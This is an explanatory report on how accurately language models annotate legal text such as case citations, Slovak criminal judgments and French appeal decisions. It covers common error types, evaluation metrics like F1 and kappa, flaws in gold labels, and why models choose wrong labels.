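# How reliably language models label legal text: common errors and what added context changes

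## What does a language model do when it labels legal text, and how can it go wrong?

Legal annotation means labeling passages of judgments, contracts and statutes with categories or values from a fixed scheme, so that people can search, count and compare them. Law students and legal database editors have long done this by hand. Researchers increasingly use large language models for it, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and generate their answers piece by piece.

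A *label* is the category or value that the model assigns. The model receives one text, the prompt, which contains the passage, a *label set* (the fixed list of labels the model may use) and usually *annotation instructions* (written rules for what each label means and when it applies). Depending on the task, the model returns a label, a quotation from the passage or a form with several fields filled in.

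A language model generates its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from its whole vocabulary rather than from a list of labels. It draws each token according to how probable it is given the preceding text. An answer such as "Distinguished" is therefore ordinary generated text that happens to match a label on the list. Only constrained decoding guarantees a match, by blocking every token that would break a set format or label set.

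### Classifying, extracting and normalising

Classifying a passage means choosing a label for the whole passage. *LAMUS* (2026), a large collection of annotated US case law, prompts a language model to give each sentence exactly one of six labels: Fact, Issue, Rule/Law/Holding, Analysis, Conclusion or Other. It also prompts the model for a short justification and a confidence score.

In extraction, the model finds the words that state a particular fact. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, worked with Slovak criminal judgments, many of them about drunk driving. In one judgment, a single sentence describes a man driving a Skoda Felicia at 22:05, a breath test of 1.27 mg/l at 22:08 and another of 1.09 mg/l at 22:42. From the three times, the model has to copy 22:05 as the time of the offence, and it has to keep each reading with its own test. Marking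 where the words appear can also go wrong, because copied text is ambiguous when the same words occur twice and models often miscount character positions. Knap and colleagues therefore have the model copy the text, and software then finds the copy in the original and wraps it in a numbered tag that later steps can refer to.

Normalising turns the extracted words into a standard value. Courts state driving bans in months, in years, or only as start and end dates, so a researcher who wants to compare bans needs each one as a duration in the same unit. Sometimes the standard value is a category, and the model is classifying again, as when it turns "Skoda Felicia passenger car" into CAR rather than MOTORCYCLE.

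### One sentence, five labels

In common-law countries, courts decide cases by reference to earlier ones, and a later decision can strengthen or weaken an earlier one. Lawyers look up this history in a citator, an index that lists the later decisions citing a case, with a short phrase describing how each one treated it.

In an invented example, an earlier case, *Tarrow v. Bell*, held that the seller of a house must tell the buyer about hidden defects. A tenant now asks for the same protection, and the court writes, "We decline to extend *Tarrow* to leases." The model must label the court's treatment of *Tarrow* as Followed, Declined to extend, Distinguished, Criticized or Overruled. Its instructions are to return one label and no other text, and to use "Declined to extend" only when a court leaves the earlier rule in place but expressly refuses to apply it to a new kind of case.

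| The model's answer | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to extend | The right label | The court leaves *Tarrow* standing for sales and refuses to carry it to leases |
| Criticized | Plausible-but-wrong label | A refusal sounds negative, but the court finds no fault with *Tarrow* |
| Distinguished | Near-miss label | The court does treat leases differently from sales, but the instructions have a more specific label for an express refusal |
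| Limited | Invented label | A sensible description that is not in the label set |
| Declined to extend rather than Distinguished | Format failure | Software that searches the answer for a label name finds two and may store the wrong one |
| (blank) | Omission | The court treated an earlier case and the answer reports nothing |

A *plausible-but-wrong label* is an allowed label that seems reasonable but does not fit the text and is not closely related to the right label. A *near-miss label* is also allowed and wrong, but it is closely related to the right one. Simple software can detect an *invented label*, which is not in the label set. It can also detect many cases of *format failure*, where the answer breaks the required output format so that software cannot read it or misreads it. These checks accept "Criticized" and "Distinguished" even when they are wrong, because both are allowed labels.

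The near miss in the table is realistic. The label set in Demir and Canbaz (2026), *Validate Your Authority*, includes both "Declined to extend by" and "Distinguished by", and professional editors have disagreed over the same pair. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, compared the two leading US citators, KeyCite and Shepard's, on seventeen cases where they used different phrases for the same later decision. In one of them, *Security Insurance v. Old Dominion Freight Line*, KeyCite used "declined to extend" and Shepard's used "distinguished". Kirschenfeld judged both phrases accurate, and he judged the same of the differing phrases in four other cases. So "Distinguished" is an error in the leases example only because the instructions specify which label takes priority.

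The choice between "declined to extend" and "distinguished" can still matter to the reader. In CEB's *Citator Definitions* (2019), the key to a citator for California law, "declined to extend" triggers a Warning that a later case disputed the earlier one's value as precedent. "Distinguished" triggers only a Caution, which means the earlier case is good law but is not binding on different facts.

Whether a label counts as invented also depends on the list the model is using. "Declined to extend" is the correct label in the table, but LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* has no entry for it, so a model working from that list would be inventing a label if it gave that answer.

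An *omission* is a failure to report something that the text contains. Omissions arise mainly in extraction, where a passage may contain any number of relevant items, or none, so an incomplete answer can look complete. Knap and colleagues asked annotators to note any further traffic violation in judgments about driving despite a ban. Such violations were rare, and 18 of the 21 disagreements between the human annotators arose because one reported a violation that the other had left out. The model's extractions showed a similar pattern.

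Errors are more serious in law than in most labelling work because a lawyer may build an argument on a case that a later court has undermined, and Kirschenfeld notes that judges rarely respond well to that. The lawyer cannot pass the responsibility to the software. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), professional duties call for evidence that the particular tool is reliable on the particular task, and they do not allow lawyers to rely on its output without verifying or reviewing it.

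### What context can add to the list of labels

*Context* here means anything given to the model besides the passage and the bare list of labels. It can be label descriptions, labelled examples, surrounding text from the document or relevant law.

Descriptions define the limits of a label, which its name often leaves unclear. For example, the name "Not Followed" does not show that, in Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite treatment definitions for cases*, the label covers both cases that a court overruled or judged to be bad law and cases that the court merely did not apply. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined why a model that saw only label names made mistakes on test sets from published language-processing research, most of it outside law. The most common cause, on 18 test sets, was an annotation convention that the label name did not state; large label sets accounted for 4.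 These counts are rough because a language model drafted the diagnoses and one of the researchers checked them. A description can also tell the model what it may infer, such as whether to answer "valid" or "unknown" when a judgment does not mention the driver's licence. Knap and colleagues ran into this problem, which a longer list of categories would not have solved.

Labelled examples are passages shown with their right answers. *Few-shot* prompting includes a few of them, and *zero-shot* prompting includes none. An example can teach the model an unstated convention. For instance, a sentence in which a court refuses to apply a rule about new cars to used ones, labelled "Declined to extend", would point the model towards the right answer on leases. Examples also show the model how to format an answer.

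Surrounding text can change how a sentence should be read. If the court's next paragraph says that *Tarrow* was wrongly reasoned from the start, "Criticized" becomes a plausible label. The sentence might instead summarise the landlord's argument, or come from a judge writing separately. Shepard's has a separate phrase for a case distinguished in a concurring opinion and gives it a neutral signal, whereas the ordinary "distinguished by" gets a caution signal. Demir and Canbaz found citations where the information needed to choose a label appeared only in a footnote.

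Relevant law supplies information that the judge took for granted and so left out of the document. A trial court can disagree with a supreme court's decision but cannot overrule it, so a model needs information about how the two courts rank before it can rule out the label "Overruled". If a statute already treats long leases as sales, the court's refusal affects fewer tenants than its wording suggests.

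### Gold labels and the scores built on them

Researchers count a model's errors by comparing its labels with *gold labels*, the reference answers for each passage, which human experts have usually agreed on. For the Slovak judgments, two law students labelled each description independently, and another person, who saw their answers but no model output, settled the disagreements. Borrowing labels from a commercial citator would be cheaper but risky. *Is it a "Good" Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews a comparison of three citators in which the result for a negatively treated case depended mainly on which service the researcher used.

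Once the gold labels are available, the usual first step is to make a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each gold label and a column for each label the model gave. This example uses invented numbers for 100 sentences and includes only three of the five labels to keep the table small.

| Gold label | Model: Distinguished | Model: Declined to extend | Model: Criticized | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
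| Distinguished | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Declined to extend | 9 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Criticized | 3 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 66 | 12 | 22 | 100 |

The correct labels are on the diagonal and total 54 + 10 + 17 = 81, an accuracy of 81%. This overall figure does not show the errors in the middle row, where the model correctly labeled only half of the 20 refusals to extend and gave nine of the other ten the near-miss label.

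*Precision* and *recall* bring this out label by label. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the model found. For "Declined to extend":

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right uses of the label}}{\text{all uses by the model}} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{right uses of the label}}{\text{all gold cases}} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.50$$

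*F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.50}{0.83 + 0.50} \approx 0.63$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that labelled all 100 sentences "Declined to extend" would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, while their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.33.

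A study with many labels often reports one average F1, which depends on how the labels are weighted. F1 in the matrix is about 0.86 for "Distinguished" and 0.81 for "Criticized". The plain mean over the three labels is 0.76, but weighting each label by how often it occurs gives 0.80, because the most common label is also the easiest. Invented labels and unreadable answers need their own column in the matrix. If the researcher drops the sentences that received them, the gold totals shrink and recall looks better than it is.

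Scoring extracted spans requires a rule for what counts as a match. Knap and colleagues accept a span that overlaps the gold span by at least half, but require a formatted value such as a date to match exactly.

*Kappa* measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The labellers can be two people, a model and the gold labels, or two runs of one model. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement, then

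$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The value of $p_e$ comes from multiplying the two labellers' shares for each label and adding the products. For the matrix, this gives 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.464, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464), or about 0.65. A model that labelled every sentence "Distinguished" would have 60% accuracy and a kappa of zero.

The correction can be large. Using the revised instructions, the Slovak students agreed on the type of vehicle in 90% of cases and on the type of road in only 71%, yet kappa was 0.60 for vehicles and 0.63 for roads. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 75% for vehicles, presumably because most of them were cars, and about 23% for roads. High kappa between runs of the same model is also weak evidence that the model is right. When Knap and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra twice on the reason why police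 had stopped the driver, kappa was 0.67 between the two runs but 0.12 between the model and the gold labels.

These scores don't show why a mismatch occurred. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) separate cases where the model failed to apply a clear rule from those where the instructions didn't cover the distinction or the gold label is doubtful. Any of these could explain the nine refusals to extend that the model labelled "Distinguished", and someone would have to reread the sentences alongside the instructions to find out. Tai and Li illustrate how much instructions can leave out with a scheme for labelling politicians' statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Independent coders with only the published instructions reached about 0.43.

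## How accurate are model labels beside those of trained people?

Language models from 2024 reported facts stated outright in a judgment, such as who won, about as accurately as law students did. They did much worse on labels that require interpretation. Trained people also disagree about those labels, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible answers. Most of the direct comparisons used models that are now about two years old, so their error rates don't show how accurate current models are. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on the easy facts, but at least one 2026 result on an interpretive label is still very poor.

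### Facts that the judgment states

Court outcomes are a natural first test because a court usually either grants or rejects a claim. Zambrano (2024), in *Case Law as Data*, tested two open models on 400 decisions of French courts of appeal, 100 each on involuntary psychiatric commitment, detention of migrants before deportation, wrongful dismissal and workplace harassment. For each decision, the model had to give two yes-or-no answers, one for the first court's decision and one for the appeal court's. The service that ran the models limited the length of their input, so Zambrano gave them only the first and last 2,000 characters of each decision, where French courts normally put the procedural history and the ruling.

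The better model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, did best overall when the prompt listed named fields to fill in, such as "courtOfAppealRuledEmployeeHarassed", without written explanations. On the appeal ruling, it made one error in 100 for commitment, one for detention, two for dismissal and eight for harassment. A prompt with explanatory comments cut the dismissal errors to one. The paper's headline figure of one error in 100 documents holds for the appeal ruling in three of the four case types, using the better prompt for each. On the first court's decision, the prompt without explanations produced between two and eight errors per 100. Across both decisions and all four case types, it gave 32 wrong answers out of 800, or 4%.

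Most of these mistakes involved claims that failed. In the dismissal cases, 88 of 100 employees won on appeal, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 88%. Both of Llama 3's errors concerned the 12 employees who lost. In the harassment cases, it missed one of 65 awards but reported an award in seven of the 35 appeals where the court refused one. A researcher counting failed harassment claims from these labels would get 29 instead of 35. The samples are also small, so one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

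Zambrano wrote all the gold labels alone, and no other person attempted the task. A later study, *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), compared Llama 3.3 70B with third-year law students on French child-custody appeals. Both labelled where each child lived just before the appeal and where the appeal court placed the child. The students received written and spoken guidelines and two weeks of daily supervision. The model received a bare JSON schema, a machine-readable list of the fields to fill in and the values allowed in each, with no definitions or examples. The table gives F1 for the students and for the model with the bare schema and with the longest prompt Zambrano tried.

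| Custody arrangement | Students | Bare schema | Longest prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the appeal: father | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Before the appeal: joint | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Before the appeal: mother | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| After the appeal: father | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| After the appeal: joint | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| After the appeal: mother | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The earlier arrangement is harder because an appeal decision may recount several previous rulings, some of them reversed or modified, and the reader has to work out which one was in force. The students' kappa was 0.64 on that question and 0.89 on the appeal outcome. With the bare schema, Llama found only 51 of 82 joint arrangements, a recall of 0.62, while the students found 63 of 70. Zambrano scored the students and the model on different numbers of rulings, so small differences in F1 mean little. The large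 gap on the earlier arrangement between the students and the model with the longest prompt is more convincing.

Unlike a label, a copied passage can be partly right. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash copy the passage that sets out exactly what the offender did from each of 400 Slovak criminal verdicts. The long prompt included a definition, worked examples and the phrases that usually open and close the passage. Two law students marked the passage in each verdict. They agreed on 97% of the verdicts, and one of the researchers settled the rest. In 91.75% of verdicts, the model's copy matched the human one to within 5% of the characters. The model never processed five of the 33 verdicts it missed, because they were too long or set off a safety filter. In many of the others, it stopped too early or continued past the end of the passage.

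These scores are high in large part because Slovak verdicts are so uniform. Hand-checked search patterns, with no language model, reached 89.5%, only nine verdicts fewer. Bendová and colleagues then assembled 200 awkward verdicts, including ones on which the search patterns had failed. The students still agreed on 95.5% of these, but the model's matches fell to 84%. The model returned no passage for 12% of the verdicts, nearly always because it followed rules in the prompt that were too narrow to cover the wording. The prompt stated that the passage ends "in 100% of cases" with the Slovak word for "therefore" or something similar.

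Models label citations less accurately than outcomes, even though both are equally explicit in the text. *The price of automated case law annotation* (Schepers, Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with trained law students and senior scholars on decisions of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. According to the abstract, reprinted in the University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2026), GPT-4o matched human accuracy on basic fields and cost much less. On citations, it had high precision but weak recall, especially for complex legal references, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated the prompt. The students were more reliable on citations but formatted them inconsistently and made careless mistakes.

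A fact can be stated explicitly and still be hard to extract. A case has only one appeal ruling to find, but a decision may cite many provisions in many forms, so there are more chances to miss one. The custody appeals are also hard because the text explicitly states several outcomes, and only one of them answers the question.

### Tests against practising lawyers

Law students may be a weak comparison for professional work. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, used a control group of lawyers in its first legal report, with tasks drawn from large US law firms. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) lists seven tasks, including document extraction, and four participating vendors. The lawyers scored 71.1% on data extraction, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark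 Study* (2025) reports that the AI tools collectively beat the lawyers on four tasks, including data extraction. The tools only matched the lawyers at building chronologies, and none beat them at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings.

The lawyer baseline for extraction was 71.1%, well short of perfect. The tools' scores call for more caution. LawNext notes that LexisNexis withdrew its product from every task except legal research after Vals had written the report, and that Thomson Reuters entered only four task areas. If vendors can choose their tasks and withdraw once they know the results, the published scores are probably higher than a typical product's would be.

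Vals AI ran a second comparison in October 2025, on 200 questions of US law. Its *VLAIR* gave accuracy half the weight in the overall score. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal products and ChatGPT all beat the lawyers and finished within four points of each other. However, the questions required finding and stating the law, which is a different skill from choosing the right label for a given passage.

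### Categories that need interpretation

Trained people also find interpretive labels hard. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students labelled 200 provisions of EU law after more than ten rounds of training, with two or three students on each category. Before any revision, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for references to other laws and 0.85 for quantities, but 0.62 for defined terms and 0.49 for prohibitions. The instructions define an obligation as required action *or inaction*, so a sentence saying the Commission "shall not" do something could plausibly be either an obligation or a prohibition. Each student also marked only 8 to 14 prohibitions, so a few disagreements lowered kappa even though raw agreement was 95%.

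Annotators also disagree when they use other labelling schemes. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) notes that agreement between three law students who labelled privacy policies was as low as 0.49 (kappa) on ambiguous categories. Giacchetta, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) found that junior legal experts often struggled to agree fully on which type of argument a court was using.

Models do poorly on many legal labels. *Lawma* tested them on 260 classification tasks built from case law, and GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, generally fell short of the accuracy that legal work requires. Unstated annotation conventions are a more likely explanation than human disagreement, which probably does not explain all of the shortfall. Much smaller models did far better after light training on labelled examples, and they would have had little to learn if the gold labels had been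 mostly arbitrary.

Newer models still fall short of trained people on some tasks. In the Slovak traffic judgments, gpt-5.6-terra agreed with the gold labels on the reason for the police stop barely more often than chance would predict. But a model can match people on an interpretive task without either being especially accurate. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-4 on a par with well-trained law students at analysing how courts interpret legal concepts.

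Accuracy on explicit facts is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the interpretive fields in the same dataset. In the custody study, Llama 3.3 also filled in 31 fields about the facts of each case, including whether each parent was fit and whether the father was "invested" with the child. Zambrano checked only the outcomes against human labels, so the strong F1 scores in the table don't measure accuracy on those 31 fields.

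### Errors and disagreement in the gold labels

Gold labels contain mistakes of their own, and these distort the scores. Suppose there are two possible labels, a share $g$ of the gold labels is wrong, and the model gives the truly right label with probability $a$, independently of the annotators' mistakes. The model then agrees with the gold label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-g) + (1-a)g$$

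If 6% of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%. On a task with two possible labels, a model that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the annotators', scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 90%, so its apparent error rate is about double its real one. But independence is a strong assumption. If a confusing sentence misleads the model and the annotator in the same way, the wrong gold label raises the model's score.

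An error rate of 6% is realistic, at least outside law. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, relabel 160 examples from each of four test sets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers, who saw neither answer, then reviewed every example where the models' combined answer differed from the original label. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, and that correcting them could raise measured model performance by up to 15%.

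This procedure favours the models somewhat. Nahum and colleagues did not review the examples where the models agreed with the original label, so they could not find mistakes that both had made. The true share of bad labels may be higher than the share they found, and correcting these shared mistakes would lower the models' scores.

Using a model to draft the gold labels creates a similar problem. For *Gavel* (2026), a benchmark on summarising long legal cases, annotators corrected GPT-5's extractions because filling in all 26 items from scratch takes too long. On the ten longest summaries, three annotators reached an average agreement score of 83.6. Sharing a draft probably made their answers more alike, and annotators can more easily overlook an item that GPT-5 left out than one it got visibly wrong. Both effects would help GPT-5 in any test against these labels.

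Several models voting together cannot replace human experts either. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, three models from different companies agreed on labels for privacy policies with a kappa of 0.858, far above the law students' kappa in their worst categories. The paper attributes this to a clear prompt and a manageable task, and warns that the models probably share much of their training data and may share its limitations.

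### Adjudication and multiple acceptable labels

Researchers usually resolve disagreements by adjudication, in which someone reviews the conflicting labels and picks one. In the EU study, the students could first revise their labels. They saw where they disagreed but not what the others had chosen, which made it harder to copy a colleague. Agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on the text of exceptions but fell from 0.78 to 0.74 on if-then statements. One of the researchers then corrected labels that misapplied the instructions.

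Having an expert settle annotators' disagreements works well when they come from carelessness or misread rules. It works less well when the text supports two readings, which is common in law. Braun's *I beg to differ* points out that much of what courts do is settle disagreements that arise partly from different interpretations of the same document. *LexRel* (2025), a benchmark on legal relations in Chinese civil cases, gave the final decision to one senior legal expert, whose kappa with the other annotators on 300 samples was 0.706. That figure measures how closely the others matched this expert, and a second senior expert might have decided some cases differently. The finished dataset still gives a single answer for each item and doesn't show which items were contested.

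Schepers and colleagues accepted answers as gold-standard only if multiple legal and computational experts had produced and reviewed them. Zambrano defended using a single annotator by arguing that legal outcomes are objective. That argument is reasonable for the appeal ruling, but less so for the earlier custody arrangement, where a second expert would at least have caught slips.

The alternative is to count either label as right where two citator phrases are both accurate, as in some of Kirschenfeld's cases. This is fairer than a test with one gold label per case, which would penalise a model for choosing the other phrase. But it also makes the test easier to pass by luck. With five labels to choose from, a random guess is right 20% of the time if one label is accepted and 40% if two are. Someone also has to decide which alternatives are defensible, preferably before seeing the model's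 answers, because a wrong label can sound reasonable too. A database usually needs one label per case. If a model switched between "Distinguished" and "Declined to extend" on near-identical cases, it could get full marks on the test, but any count of the two labels would be meaningless.

Experts can also grade the model's answers directly, without a gold label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators rated a language model's statements of the legal issues in 50 judgments on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.84 for legal language and 4.61 for whether the issue was suitably general. Two annotators gave the same score for generality in only 64.3% of cases, though they were within a point of each other in 92.9%. This kind of grading allows for several good answers, but a grader who starts from a fluent answer may accept an issue they would never have identified themselves.

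## Why does a model pick an allowed label that does not fit, or miss one that does?

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a model gives an allowed label that does not fit. It may rely on what the label's name ordinarily means, match words in the passage, favour common labels, or respond to a prompt that pushes it to report something when there is nothing to report. The first explanation has the best experimental support, though much of that evidence comes from political texts and small models from 2024. When current models search thousands of documents, they often miss an item because they never processed the document that contains it.

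### What a label's name ordinarily means

The labels "Riot" and "Criticized" are ordinary words, and a model learns their usual meanings from its training text. Annotation instructions can define them more narrowly. If the usual meaning influences the model's output more than the narrower definition does, the resulting label looks right to anyone who has not read the instructions.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested this on three sets of annotation instructions that political scientists had written for human coders. The sets have 12 labels for political violence in Pakistan, 8 for protests in the United States, and 142 for statements in party manifestos. Such projects define even common words like "protest" differently. The US project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another scheme, CAMEO, does not.

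Halterman and Keith gave the full instructions to four open models that were small even for 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then ran seven tests on the Pakistan data, the first four on all the models and the last three on only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Return only labels from the label set | Good, except for OLMo-7B |
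| Definition recovery | Name the label for a definition copied from the instructions | Good, except for OLMo-7B |
| Example recovery | Label the examples that the instructions already contain | Good, except for OLMo-7B |
| Order | Give the same answers when the labels appear in a different order | All four models changed some answers |
| Exclusion rule | Obey an exception added to a definition | Poor |
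| Meaningless names | Work from definitions when the names are LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Less accurate |
| Swapped names | Follow the definitions after the names trade places | Less accurate |

The first three tests only require matching text within the prompt, so most of the models could evidently find the definitions. The last three measure whether the models applied those definitions.

The exclusion test added the note "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" to a definition, and a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly for all four combinations of original and modified definition and document. This is a harsh test because a model that mislabels the original document fails however it handles the exclusion. Mistral-7B's F1 on this dataset was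 only 0.53, so some of the failures had nothing to do with the exclusion rule.

The two name tests provide more direct evidence. A model that relied only on definitions would do equally well with real, meaningless and swapped label names. Both models did worse when the names were meaningless or swapped.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the instructions step by step and retested Mistral-7B. The complete instructions gave the best score. Without the clarifications and examples, however, label names alone did better than label names with one-sentence definitions. This surprising result comes from one small model on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about definitions in general.

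The two researchers then read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers and the explanations it generated. Mistral-7B chose an allowed label that was wrong because of faulty reasoning or a misunderstood meaning in 50% of the 24 answers on Pakistan, 26% of the 50 on US protests and 29% of the 62 on manifestos. In another 4% to 10% of answers, they attributed the mismatch to an error in the gold label. One passage described heavy gunfire on an army post after a Taliban deadline had expired. Mistral-7B labelled it "Attack on state", which the instructions reserve for attacks by another country's armed forces. It chose this label even though its explanation identified the attackers as non-state.

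Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. The training set had about 21,000 examples, though the model's training error levelled off after roughly a tenth of them. The gains were smaller on manifestos (0.15 to 0.38) and on US protests (0.65 to 0.72). Models fine-tuned on one set of instructions still did poorly with instructions they had not been trained on. The training seems to have taught them what these labels mean in practice without making them better at following definitions.

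Later studies disagree about how strongly a label's name affects a model's choice. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models generally gave an explicit definition more weight than what they had learned in training, although this varied by model and task. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose a label when the definitions conflicted with the names. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on three political codebooks. It reassigned the definitions to different label names and checked whether each prediction followed the new definition, kept the original pairing of name and definition, or did neither. Models rarely treated the new definitions as authoritative, and fine-tuning strengthened the original pairing.

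Part of the disagreement may come from the swap itself. A prompt that puts the definition of a riot under the name "Assassination" looks like a mistake, and a careful human coder might also trust the name or ask what the author meant. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), which applied similar tests to political event coding, acknowledges that some definitions and instructions still mentioned labels by their old names after the swap. Swap tests can show that names influence the answer, but not how many everyday errors names cause, because in everyday use the name and the definition mostly agree. In law, the risk of such errors should be greatest for terms like KeyCite's "Not Followed", whose definition is broader than the phrase suggests.

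Label names matter much less once a model has trained on the labels. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models to find names in news text and classify each as a person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. When they replaced the four labels with the letters A to D before training, average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

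### Words and facts that suggest the wrong label

A model may pick a label because a word in the passage matches it, even if the passage does not meet the label's definition. One news story in Halterman and Keith's sample described about three dozen people at "a rally" outside a statehouse. Mistral-7B labelled it "Rally", although it was a "Demonstration" under the instructions. Word matching also produces right answers. A manifesto promise to end government corruption was correctly labelled "Political corruption", so a good score does not rule out word matching.

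This evidence comes from reading outputs, without a controlled test. In the rally story, the misleading word is also the label's name, so the error could come from that match or from what the model associates with the word. An example from Zhan and colleagues separates these explanations better. Their dataset's rules put adjectives derived from place names under "Miscellaneous", so "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" belongs there, but the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled it a location. No word in the passage resembles "location", so the error probably comes from what the model associates with "Permian".

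The facts of a case, like its wording, can lead a model to the wrong label. *LexRel* has models choose from 265 types of legal relation in Chinese civil cases, such as a loan contract or liability for a traffic accident. A legal relation requires rights and obligations between the parties, and many everyday relationships create none that matter to the case. In one example, an insured driver crashed while drunk and fled. The model correctly gave the gold label, a property insurance contract, but added liability for a motor vehicle accident because the facts included an accident. According to the benchmark's error analysis, the accident involved no clear rights and obligations. That is debatable, since the police had found the driver fully responsible, but the facts include no injured party or claim.

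This kind of error appeared in 81.1% of the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and in 28.6% of those of o3-mini, an early-2025 OpenAI model that did best on the benchmark. These percentages probably count whole answers for a case, each of which can contain several labels, because only about 23% of o3-mini's individual labels were wrong. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because for this step it named the relation types without defining them or explaining how a legal relationship differs from an ordinary one.

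### Common labels and rare ones

LexRel's error analysis also found that models replace rare types of relation with common ones. In one case, a village agent sold pesticides on behalf of a regional manager for a 13% commission. The right label was a commission agency contract, but the model gave two types that are more common, a mandate contract and a sales contract.

The scores fit this pattern. o3-mini's F1 was 0.762 when all predictions were pooled, which gives common types more weight, but only 0.441 when every type counted equally. The proposed explanation is that rare types appear too seldom in training for models to learn them well. However, the gap could also arise without a preference for common labels. Some rare types may be harder to label, and if a type occurs only once or twice in the test, one or two misses can bring its F1 to zero.

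Mistral-7B overused a rare label in the US protest data, which is difficult to explain by a preference for common labels. "Protest" is the right label for 647 of the 1,009 stories and "Demonstration" for only 17, yet Mistral-7B labelled roughly 150 stories "Demonstration" and was right about three of them (recall 0.18, precision 0.02). On the manifestos, it gave the label for government efficiency to about 350 of 1,732 statements, when only 39 should have had it. A model without labelled examples has no information about which labels are common in a particular dataset. If it favours some labels, they are more likely to be familiar from its training text or vague enough to suit many passages.

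Rare labels also get worse scores for a purely arithmetical reason. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that contain an item, $r$ the model's recall and $f$ the share of documents without the item for which the model reports one anyway. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a model finds a clause in 90% of the contracts that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If half of the contracts contain the clause, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If only one contract in 20 contains it, precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. The model is equally good at telling contracts apart in both cases, but precision is lower in the second because more contracts lack the clause and can be wrongly labeled.

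This effect is probably visible in contract review. Much of the research uses the dataset in *CUAD* (2021), for which legal experts labelled more than 13,000 clauses in 510 contracts. The labels cover 41 types of information, from the governing law to caps on liability. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, found that GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of about 0.9 or more on "Governing Law" and "Parties" but close to zero on "Uncapped Liability" and "Joint IP Ownership". Some of this contrast comes from the data. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, points out that 83 of the 102 test contracts have a governing-law clause and all 102 name their parties, so a model that always reports the parties is never wrong about whether they are present.

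Tekin's own experiment used RoBERTa, an older kind of model that selects passages rather than generating text. Its recall was fairly similar for clause types that are common in the training data (84.3%) and those that are rare (77.9%), but its precision fell from 23.5% for the common types to 1.5% for the rare ones. Tekin warns that the rare types may differ in other ways too, so frequency alone may not explain the drop.

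### Finding something when nothing is there

A false find is an item that the model reports but the text does not contain, the opposite of an omission. Generative models seem more prone to false finds than the systems they are replacing. Zhan and colleagues sorted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and BERT-MRC, an older extraction model, made on the same news text. Both models had been trained on the task, and their overall accuracy was close.

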